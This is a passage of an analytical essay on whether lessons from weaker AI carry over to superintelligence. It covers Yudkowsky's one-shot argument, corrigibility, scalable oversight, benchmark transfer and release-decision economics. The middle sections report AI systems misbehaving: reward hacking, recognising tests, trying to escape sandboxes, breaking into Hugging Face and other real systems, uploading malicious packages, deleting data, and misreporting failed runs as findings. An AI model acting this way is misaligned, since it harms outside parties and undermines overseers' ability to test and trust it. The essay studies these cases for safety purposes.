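In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky uses space probes to show how hard it is to get something right when nobody can repair it later. NASA had tested the Mars Observer on the ground, had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but it lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators think that during eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth had reproduced, fuel and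 oxidiser vapours slowly leaked into the feed lines, then exploded when the engine restarted.

In another of his examples, engineers on Earth could fix mistakes in the Viking 1 lander by sending it new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, so the lander never received another message. A company that plans to correct its AI after release similarly depends on the AI continuing to accept corrections.

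These cases show that experience and good theory can still fall short, but not how often. Viking 1 had landed on its first attempt and worked for six years before the fatal update. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that AI differs from a probe because researchers can safely experiment only on systems that could not kill everyone, and a capable system may behave differently once it can. He compares such testing to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

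### What people can learn beforehand

The most common reply to Yudkowsky is that a critical try still leaves plenty of time to learn. He agrees, and gives the example of the Mars Observer, which NASA's earlier work brought close to success. He complains that critics attack him for claiming that experiments teach nothing, which he never said. Several commenters on his essay concluded that the dispute is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker AI will still hold for stronger AI, and they thought his examples could not settle that.

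Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher whose earlier criticism came up in the discussion, put his own view in a form that makes the disagreement clearer. Each new level of capability carries some risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and work on weaker systems can substantially change that risk. If the risk at level i is rᵢ, given that people have survived so far, the chance of getting through n levels is

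P(survival) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

With five levels and an invented 10% risk of failure at each, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If earlier work halves each risk, the chance rises to 77%. If someone thinks one level carries a 95% risk that work on weaker systems hardly reduces, their result is below 5% whatever the risks at the other levels. Marks and Yudkowsky can both accept the formula even if they assign different risks.

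The time available for study also matters. In a discussion of *the problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (where Yudkowsky and Soares work), a commenter thought a takeover would be about three times less likely if researchers had three years to study AI close to human level before it became superintelligent. Another commenter doubted that anybody could model such a period with much confidence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a direct reply to the book, grants that a takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's confidence of more than 98%. This position seems right about the critical try. Having only one chance makes an error far more serious, but confidence that high also needs strong evidence that rehearsals will fail.

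Yudkowsky also objects to the proposal that many AI systems could keep one another in check. He argues that everyone dies if that arrangement fails, so setting it up is itself a critical try. He also expects superintelligent systems to bargain with each other and leave humans out. The first objection is correct and applies to any plan, including a permanent ban on superintelligence, since a ban could fail too. The second is a prediction about behaviour and needs its own support.

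### Where careful iteration might succeed

Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, tested Wentworth's mechanisms against an imaginary case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025). The case concerns Yunna, a roughly human-level AI that can run as thousands of cooperating copies. Her makers have trained her to be corrigible, which means accepting correction and shutdown and reporting any sign of scheming. The training examples contain mistakes, so she is only approximately corrigible. Very cautious people control how many copies run, read her reasoning, inspect her internal workings and set traps for her. Harms asks whether they could gradually improve her until she was fully corrigible.

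He thinks watchers would have a fair chance of noticing a sudden jump and shutting Yunna down. Deception and hidden problems would be harder to catch, since she might learn to give convincing accounts of her own corrigibility without realising they are misleading. He worries most about confusion over the goal, because nobody can define corrigibility exactly, and an AI that helps philosophers define it might persuade them to accept its own mistaken definition.

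Harms groups Wentworth's concerns into three and gives rough odds for each. He puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a jump, 50% from deception or hidden problems and 70% from confusion about the goal. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms presents this as thinking aloud, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the three dangers are independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30% if careless projects tend to fail in every way and careful ones in none, or as low as zero if the dangers tend to affect different projects. Even 30% is poor odds for a project that Harms assumes to be extremely careful and free of competition. He calls trying to build a corrigible superintelligence reckless, and defends only the claim that it might work.

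Wentworth replied in the comments that training rewards what Yunna says rather than how she thinks. An AI can get a good score by appearing to search its own mind for problems, which may be easier than really doing so. Harms compared judging an AI's thinking to teaching algebra. A teacher cannot see understanding directly, but gains evidence of it as a student solves harder problems with the teacher out of the room. Wentworth answered that people who rely on such indirect signs usually turn out to be measuring something else. In his view, the signs may be as likely to move their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one, and they would do better to ignore them.

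In terms of Bayes' theorem, Harms believes that each passed test has a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1, while Wentworth believes that nobody knows whether the ratio is above or below 1. Researchers can first try their methods on a known case, as with the grading program of unknown accuracy. They can deliberately train a model with a hidden fault and check whether the methods find it. Success would show that the methods give some information about similar faults, but not that they would work on a fault no one had thought of.

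### Irving's phase shift

Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, an alignment research organisation, and previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he says the figure isn't precise. It reflects several basic disputes about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until people can no longer change course.

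Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language news report, explains where Irving's 50% came from. He had earlier decided that the risk lay between 10% and 90% and that he could not narrow it, so he took the middle. He does not expect his estimate to leave that range before humanity either survives or dies out. As with the coin of unknown bias, 50% alone does not show how unsure he is. Some decisions do not depend on where in the range the risk lies. For example, a rule worth adopting whenever the risk exceeds 0.5% is worth adopting even at the low end of Irving's range.

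Irving doubts trial and error mainly because he expects what he calls a phase shift. At present, people can usually tell whether a model has done a task well, and training rewards it accordingly. Once models do work that people cannot judge, developers will have to rely on other AI systems to judge it, an approach known as scalable oversight. All the evidence that present methods work comes from before this change. Irving says he and Dario Amodei were already arguing about it at OpenAI around 2018, when Amodei expected good behaviour in training to carry over as models grew.

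Irving uses the board game Go to illustrate the problem. If developers train a program against a single weak opponent, it learns moves that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, a model trained by a judge weaker than itself may learn to satisfy the judge but perform badly at the real task.

Tom Reed, who interviewed him for the podcast, pointed out that such a fault should also hold back capabilities, which would give people more time. Irving replied that developers can fix failures of capability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once seemed superhuman when it played against itself, but a human player soundly beat it. The team changed the training and tried again, but a misaligned superintelligence might not allow a second attempt.

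Irving supposes that each new generation has a 20% chance of failing on capability and a 20% chance of failing on alignment. If developers can retry after a capability failure, five successful generations take about six attempts on average. If any alignment failure is fatal, the chance of getting through five generations is 0.8⁵, or 33%. That second assumption has not held so far. Irving says that companies have released models that lied more than earlier ones, and then fixed them.

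Experiments at OpenAI give some support to his worry about judges. Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win with a long, complicated argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate. The team had found and repaired other weaknesses in the debate rules, but never solved this one, even though it was visible early and harmed nobody.

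Trial and error has not eliminated reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Companies have seen it for years and tried hard to remove it, but their released models still do it. Irving takes this as evidence that the companies do not understand training well enough. It also shows that people can notice and survive a failure without being able to fix it.

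Several results would count against the phase shift. Researchers could let people who cannot judge a subject supervise a model's work on it, then have experts check what the model learned. If models stayed honest as the gap in knowledge widened, a sudden change at human level would look less likely. Stronger debaters would make such experiments more informative, because present models lose accuracy after a few exchanges, while people can argue a point through dozens. Irving would also value a mathematical proof, even for a simplified model, that some method of oversight keeps working as AI gets stronger. He says no existing method has such a proof.

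Some evidence already points away from his fears. He cites an OpenAI study in which training on good behaviour in one area improved behaviour in others, the reverse of emergent misalignment. A computer could also check the Riemann proof, even though nobody could have checked it by reading it. But computer checking is reassuring only for work with an answer a computer can check. There is no such test for whether an AI's advice on running a country is good, or whether its report on its own successor is honest.

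Irving admits he was surprised by how much trial and error has been possible with models that are already superhuman at some tasks, but he gives this less weight than people at the companies do because he does not think the shift has happened yet. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, though it could take ten or twenty, and he wants development to pause before then. His prediction that the disputes will stay open depends partly on this timeline. Experiments on judges and debates could narrow the disputes in ten years, but if he is right about the shorter timeline, people may still be arguing about when superintelligence will arrive a week before somebody trains it.

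## Whether test results carry over to real use and to stronger systems

A failure that people catch early and survive is useful only if its lesson still applies later, which is the fourth premise of learning by building. The lesson may not carry over if a model does worse in real use than in a test, if a product helps in one place but not in another, or if a stronger model behaves differently from the one people studied.

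### From tests to everyday work

AI models that can prove famous theorems still make mistakes on questions most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, in groups of four similar ones. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and similar questions, they averaged 85.8%. One weaker model could solve almost every group on some of its tries, but fewer than a fifth of them reliably.

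Arithmetic explains part of this drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four questions in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴), but will finish fifty easy steps without a mistake only 22% of the time. In practice, mistakes cluster, and about 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a company that uses the models only for text should see fewer.

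The exam also makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

Asking a question several times can show that a model's answers vary, but it won't reveal an error the model makes every time. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on problems from a graduate economics exam. Adding irrelevant information to the problems cut accuracy from 55% to 44% when the models gave only an answer. Their answers were as stable over five rounds as they had been without it. Real questions often include irrelevant details, so an exam without them can overestimate how well a model will do at work.

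The system people use may also differ from the one testers examined. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis in which Epoch AI changed the software that controls a model and gives it tools. That change alone moved GPT-5's score on a programming test by up to 11 points and another model's by up to 15. A third model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% on a science test through some hosting companies and below 40% through others, partly because some companies cut answers short.

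Epoch AI has also tried models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff grade the results by the standards they apply to employees. The score is the share of those standards the work meets, and Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

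A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, none of which met the standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on Epoch's own tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. An employer looking only at the index would have had no reason to prefer either. The tasks came from one organisation, so another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite ranking.

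In the October trial, models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Benchmarks are likely to miss this difference because, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, benchmark designers favour tasks a computer can grade, which leaves out much of the messier work people do. The paper also reports that between June and October, the length of task that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than benchmark trends implied.

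### From one classroom to another

Two randomised trials of AI tutors, both published in 2026, produced different results. *Google and Fab AI Demonstrate AI’s Impact on Math Education* describes Google's trial of its Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, reports on a trial in Tennessee of Khanmigo, the tutor from the learning website Khan Academy.

| Place | Participants | How they used the tutor | Result |
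|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students aged about 12 to 15, in 48 classrooms | Teachers built it into half of their maths lessons for eight weeks | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee | Students in 18 middle schools | It was available in daily remedial maths sessions over two years | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

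Differences in how much students used the tutor may explain much of the difference between the two trials' results. In Sierra Leone, where teachers led the lessons, 69% of students met the target for use, compared with a typical 5% for voluntary educational software. The Tennessee students seldom used their tutor. If a tutor raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations for students who used it enough and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.26 standard deviations if 69% of students used it enough, and 0.02 if 5% did.

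A tutor might fail to help because students rarely use it, or because they rely on it and learn less. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies with strong causal evidence. Students did better while they had access to AI, but results were mixed when they worked without it. A school that measures only the quality of homework could therefore conclude that a tutor helps students learn when it does not.

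Even the way a result is described may not carry over to other settings. Google equated the Sierra Leone gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that students there normally gain about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. In a school system where students normally gain 0.4 standard deviations a year, the same effect would equal about eight months of progress.

Emily, in *It Sounds Like Your Mind is on a Different Kind of Angle*, objects that Google was studying its own product, and that education effects become meaningful only at around 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Google's stake in the result is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the trial, although Google registered its plan in advance, which limits how far a company can pick favourable results afterwards. As for the effect size, that threshold is high for an eight-week programme.

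AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November update of the earlier review, counts 52 causal studies, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies tested tools for students in American schools, and the review warns against generalising from them to American schools as a whole. As with METR's trial of programmers, each result describes particular people using a particular version of a tool.

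### From one model to the next

Developers often have to judge a new model partly by what they know about older ones. Anthropic published figures in September 2026 that show how unreliable this can be. The company gave eight of its models a simulated hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. It counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. In a second set of simulations, of ordinary programming work, it counted how often each model tried to leave its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

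| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Extrapolating from the first four figures for the hacking exercise would not have predicted 82% for Mythos 5 or 12% for Sonnet 5. The two tests also rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but acted harmfully in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order, because the results depend on how the AI system running the simulations behaves.

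A change in training may explain part of Mythos 5's result. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. One practised on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other trained without these tasks, and staff found it more pleasant to use. This second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers that decision a mistake. When it later trained a version of Mythos 5 with more such tasks, the model less often explained away evidence that it should stop.

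Another experiment shows the effect of training more directly. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat for reward carried out the attack in 38% of runs. That training alone raised the rate from 0% to 38%, and every new release involves new training.

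Greater ability can also reveal a tendency that was already there. The chance that a model causes a harm is the chance that it is able to, multiplied by the chance that it would if able:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(would | able)

Suppose a model would break into an outside system 20% of the time if it could, but has the skill in only 1% of cases. It will break in during 0.2% of test runs. If its successor is equally willing and has the skill in 90% of cases, the rate will be 18%. Anthropic made the break-ins in its Hugging Face simulation easy so that the test would measure willingness instead of skill.

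These comparisons cover models released within months of each other, so they give no direct evidence about a much stronger system. They do show that a developer needs to test each new model separately. Epoch's trial supports the same conclusion for useful work. If its October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's update raised the score by 17 points and OpenAI's left it unchanged.

### When a model recognises a test

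A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. To detect this, they read the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and ask it afterwards what it thought was happening. They also rerun the model from the middle of a test after changing the clues about whether the setting is real, and examine its internal activity for signs that differ from its statements. None of these methods is conclusive. Models do not write down everything that affects their decisions, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers changed depending on how researchers asked.

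In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. This fits Pachocki's prediction that better models would recognise tests more often. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which Zvi takes as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

A simple calculation shows how that could be true. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, and h the rate at which it misbehaves when it does not recognise a test. If it always behaves well in tests it recognises, testers will measure a rate t:

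t = (1 − r) × h, and so h = t / (1 − r)

If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, misbehaves in 1% of tests overall and recognises half of them, its true rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If a later model also misbehaves in 1% of tests but recognises 90% of them, its true rate is 10%. If a model recognises every test, a good score provides no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of how often current models recognise tests.

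Anthropic's results show that a test can also exaggerate danger. In every severely harmful run of its hacking exercise, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The models were right, since the exercise was a simulation. If they would have behaved better in a situation they knew to be real, the test exaggerated the danger. However, Mythos 5 had also reached this conclusion on the real internet, despite considerable evidence against it. Testers therefore can't dismiss a bad result just because the model thought nobody could get hurt.

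### Tests that harmed outsiders

Several of the most informative events of 2026 happened by accident during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well they could exploit software flaws. Two METR researchers and a colleague spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that unintended faults in the test had made impossible. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, and they attacked despite recognising that this was outside their task.

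Wijk and colleagues had little time to investigate more than 70,000 messages and files, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from their data. These problems do not affect the main finding, that agents would cooperate on this scale without being told to.

Anthropic found four incidents of its own. In each, a Claude model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An unreleased model broke into an outside system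 but stopped after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 6% of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

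Anthropic at first thought its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. So even after people discover a failure, they may learn the wrong lesson from it. They may also take months to discover it, as with the fourth incident, which happened in January and which Anthropic did not find until August.

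Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the setting was real. After the incidents drew attention to this combination, Anthropic could reproduce much of the behaviour in a closed simulation. As with lithium-7 before Castle Bravo, a smaller and safer experiment could have revealed the problem if somebody had thought to run one. Instead, the problem emerged in incidents that affected companies and users who had never agreed to take part.

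### Measuring and improving transfer

A supporter of learning by building can reply that people can measure how well results carry over, and improve it. They need to know two things, which simulations and monitoring can supply separately:

P(harm in a run) = P(dangerous situation) × P(harmful action | dangerous situation)

In the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed, models broke into real systems in six, or about 1 in 23,500. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 acted harmfully 82% of the time. These figures are compatible because the simulation puts the model in a dangerous situation every time. If such a situation came up once in 10,000 runs, a model that acted harmfully in 82% of them would do harm about once in 12,000 runs. Anthropic says it does not yet know how often the situation arises in ordinary use. Monitoring a limited release would help a company estimate this.

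Monitoring can also stop some failures. Anthropic checked whether existing safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on its released models, which it had switched off for the tests, would have blocked all three. A system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect would have blocked two. A monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the most serious one, the Mythos 5 incident. Real use may therefore be safer than a test without safeguards, though no single safeguard is enough.

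Tests are also becoming more realistic. Anthropic now runs its simulations of the incidents as a standard check before release, and OpenAI built a new test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Developers can also narrow a gap once they have measured it. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam's easy questions over six months. Epoch removed one chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

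This reply is strongest for situations people already know about. Anthropic replayed the records of three incidents to newer models, stopping just before a harmful step. Opus 5 declined to continue every time in the Mythos 5 case, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 case and almost never in the third. These are rough measures, because each replay tested only one step, after actions another model had taken. Even so, a developer who had built a test from the Mythos 5 case alone would have thought the problem was solved.

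Knowing the cause of a failure would help people judge which other situations and models it might affect. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigators to establish whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address it. Anthropic looked for a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one. It found that newer models showed less of this bias, but it expects tests to become harder to design as models get better at recognising them.

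## Deciding before the uncertainty is resolved

Companies and governments often have to decide about an AI system before they know how it will behave. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such decisions, and different rules can lead to opposite choices about the same system. But the best choice often depends less on the rule than on how people would discover a harm and whether they could undo it.

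### Release now or wait

Suppose a company has built an AI system that it could use for two periods, gaining 10 in each. The system has a flaw with probability p, and releasing a flawed system causes an irreversible loss of 100. If the company waits for one period, it will learn whether the system is flawed, but it gives up that period's 10.

For a company that maximises expected utility, the options have these values:

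Release now: 20 − 100p

Wait: 10(1 − p)

Never release: 0

After waiting, the company releases the system only if it is sound, so it gains 10 with probability 1 − p and otherwise gets nothing. Waiting beats releasing now when

10(1 − p) > 20 − 100p, and so p > 1/9

If p is 5%, releasing now is worth 15 and waiting is worth 9.5. If p is 15%, releasing now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 8.5. Someone who compared releasing now only with never releasing would release at any p below 20%. If p is between 11% and 20%, that would be a mistake, because waiting to learn more before deciding has a higher value.

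### When the probability is a range

Now suppose experts can say only that p lies between 0.01 and 0.3, and that research during the wait would reveal nothing. The choice is then between releasing now and never releasing.

Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Under minimax regret, they work out how far each option would fall short of the best option in the same circumstances, and choose the one whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.

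| Option | Expected value if p = 0.01 | Expected value if p = 0.3 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 19 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

A company that follows maximin never releases the system, and one that follows minimax regret releases it. A company that maximises expected utility has to pick a single p. At the midpoint of the range, 0.155, release is worth 4.5, but the experts' statement gives no reason to think the midpoint is more likely than any other value.

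Minimax regret is sensitive to details. If the top of the range were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the largest regret from releasing would be 20, and the company would never release. It would also never release if it calculated regret from final outcomes instead of expected values, because releasing a flawed system yields −80 and releasing a sound one yields only 20.

Adding an option can change the company's choice even if the company would not choose the new option. Suppose the company could instead spend its money on defences that are worth 15 if p is 0.3 and lose 10 if p is 0.01. The largest regret from these defences is 29, so the company would not choose them. But the regret from releasing at p = 0.3 rises to 25, because the defences would have done better. Never releasing still has a largest regret of 19, which is now the smallest of the three, so the company would choose never to release.

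### When the company can catch the harm

The picture changes if the harm develops slowly enough for the company to notice it in the first period and withdraw the system. Suppose this limits the damage to 20. Releasing a flawed system then brings 10 − 20 = −10, and the value of releasing now is

20(1 − p) − 10p = 20 − 30p

Release has a higher expected value than waiting for the researchers' answer whenever p is below 1/2. For any p between 0.01 and 0.3, the expected value of release is at least 11 and that of waiting is at most 9.9, so release is the better choice under both maximin and minimax regret when they are applied to expected values.

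If the company would learn nothing by waiting, it should release at any p up to 2/3. When p is above 1/2, it expects to lose money in the first period, but the loss is worth accepting because the company learns from the release whether to continue in the second.

In practice, the company may only have some chance, c, of catching the harm in time. The value of releasing now is then

20 − p(100 − 70c)

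If p is 0.2, releasing is better than an informative wait only if c is above 4/7, about 57%. Two people who agree on how likely a flaw is can therefore still disagree about release, because someone who fears deceptive systems will put c much lower than someone who expects failures to show up early.

### Learning that comes with time

The argument for waiting comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that a developer could build on later but could not restore. If people may find out later how valuable the land is, they have an extra reason to preserve it for now, even if they do not mind taking risks. Economists call the extra value of preserving it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the release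 example with p at 15%, waiting is worth 8.5 if it provides information and nothing if it does not, since the company would then still not know enough to release the system with only one period left. The quasi-option value is the difference, 8.5.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that this argument assumes information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. It also matters which costs are irreversible. The OECD notes that money spent on specialised equipment, such as fishing boats, can be impossible to recover. A rule that forces companies to build costly safety facilities may therefore impose irreversible costs too.

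Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a technology that every sector of the economy could adopt. It makes output grow faster, but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Damage is proportional to the technology's power. People start with a probability μ that a disaster will come at all, and if one is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ. Each year without a disaster makes people more optimistic:

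dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, μ, the probability of an eventual disaster, starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is for the safest sectors to adopt the technology first and the others to follow as confidence grows. They assume that a disaster would cost one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

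Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do would exceed its output. One reason is that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a permanent disaster would sacrifice far more than a short delay would. For smaller damages, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

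Firms left alone would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. A social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that harms democracy. A single tax on all users can slow adoption but cannot correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until people know more about its risks.

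The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the assumption that every year without a disaster is evidence of safety. People who expect danger only from much more capable AI would reject that assumption. People in the model also learn equally fast whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and they suggest that later models include learning from early adoption.

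### Learning that comes from use

Joshua Gans's model makes learning depend on use. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, there are two periods, and a harmful system does more damage than good in each. If a fraction x of potential users adopt it in the first period, people notice the harm, if there is one, with probability x. If they notice nothing, their probability of harm falls from μ to

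μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

If the probability of harm starts at 50%, a release to half of the users that reveals no harm lowers it to 33%. Without a release, it stays at 50% however long people wait.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms without releasing the system, and asks how each kind of learning should change early adoption.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
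|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt earlier | Optimists adopt later, and some pessimists earlier |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt later, and pessimists do not change |

An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm on present evidence. In the case where the company catches the harm at a cost of 20, it learns from use and can still reverse the release. That is why even some pessimists should release a system they expect to lose money at first.

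If adoption is irreversible, a partial release can be best. Suppose a system brings 10 per period if everyone uses it, does 20 of damage per period if it is harmful, and has a 50% chance of being harmful. Releasing it to everyone breaks even on average, and never releasing it brings nothing. Releasing it to half of the users also breaks even in the first period, but the second goes as follows:

| Situation | Probability | Second-period result |
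|---|---|---|
| Harmless, so everyone uses it | 50% | 10 |
| Harmful and noticed, but half of the users cannot stop | 25% | −5 |
| Harmful and unnoticed, so everyone uses it | 25% | −10 |

The average is 5 − 1.25 − 2.5 = 1.25, so the partial release beats both alternatives.

The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratories work well for products that behave the same way outside them, but badly where people change their behaviour in response. A laboratory cannot show how students will study once all their classmates have AI, and the results of the tutor trials depended heavily on how students used the product. But a closed simulation can reveal a good deal about AI agents that break into other computers, as Anthropic found after its incidents.

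The model also makes harm proportional to use, so a small release can do only a little damage. This assumption is reasonable for misinformation or lost jobs, which are among the harms Gans mainly has in mind. It does not hold for a first critical try, in which one copy of a system could do irreparable damage. Restricting the number of users would not limit that kind of harm, and the model gives no reason to release early in that case.

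### Testing, liability and approval

A government also has to decide what to require of developers who disagree with it about the risks. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough by itself. If testing was cheap, requiring it and holding developers liable for harm came close to the best possible result. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* presented this combination as a way to reduce the risks without stifling innovation.

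The revised version, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), instead recommends mandatory testing on a limited group of users, followed by a regulator's decision to approve or withdraw the system. Liability works in their model if developers and society agree about the risks, but it fails if developers are more optimistic and the regulator cannot tell what they believe.

In the release example, suppose the regulator puts p at 0.3 and the developer puts it at 0.01. If the developer has to pay for the whole loss of 100, it expects to pay only 1 and gain 19 overall, so it releases the system. The regulator expects a net loss of 10. A developer that would go bankrupt before paying the full 100 has even less reason to hold back.

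A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. If the regulator instead taxed the developer in advance for the expected harm, the tax would have to depend on the developer's beliefs, because an optimist expects a good result from testing and would otherwise test on too many people. Developers would then pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

The right size for the test depends on how quickly it produces information. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first users are the most informative. For example, suppose the chance of getting an answer rises with the square root of the number of users, and a million users would give an answer for certain. Then 10,000 users give a 10% chance and 250,000 give a 50% chance.

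The model assumes that the regulator can reverse a release. If nobody can, testing on users has no value in the model, and the regulator should allow only systems whose expected benefits already exceed their expected harm. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the result by society's beliefs, not the developer's. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy will keep a useful system off the market. They accept that liability works better where developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree.

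### Sunstein on maximin

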